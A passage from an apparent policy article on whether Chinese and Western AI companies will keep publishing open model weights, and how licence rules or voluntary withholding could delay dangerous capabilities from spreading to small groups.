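At 99 per cent each, it rises to 93 per cent. These percentages are invented, and real companies watch one another, which could make them all more cautious or start a rush to publish. Companies also have a strong reason to publish. ChinaTalk points out that openness brought Chinese companies trust and users around the world, although it cost them revenue. A company that kept publishing after its rivals stopped would attract the customers who want to download a model.

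A licence rule from Beijing would largely solve this problem inside China, because it would bind all seven companies. It wouldn't bind Mistral in France or the American companies that publish open models. BIS did not restrict published weights in 2025, and many in the American industry want to keep it that way. If Beijing became strict while Washington encouraged scheduled open releases, the most capable downloadable models might soon be American.

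Chinese restrictions would also let the Chinese state keep using a model that nobody else may download. They would not address Amodei's fear of a secret military model, and Beijing might prefer to keep the capability to itself. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards AI's cyber abilities as strategic assets.

For now, once someone has trained a dangerous model, only the developer's decision to withhold the weights can keep it from small groups. Withholding them could plausibly add months to the lag, or longer for biology if developers leave the dangerous data out of training and both governments insist on it. But if a single company published the weights anyway, the delay would end for everyone.
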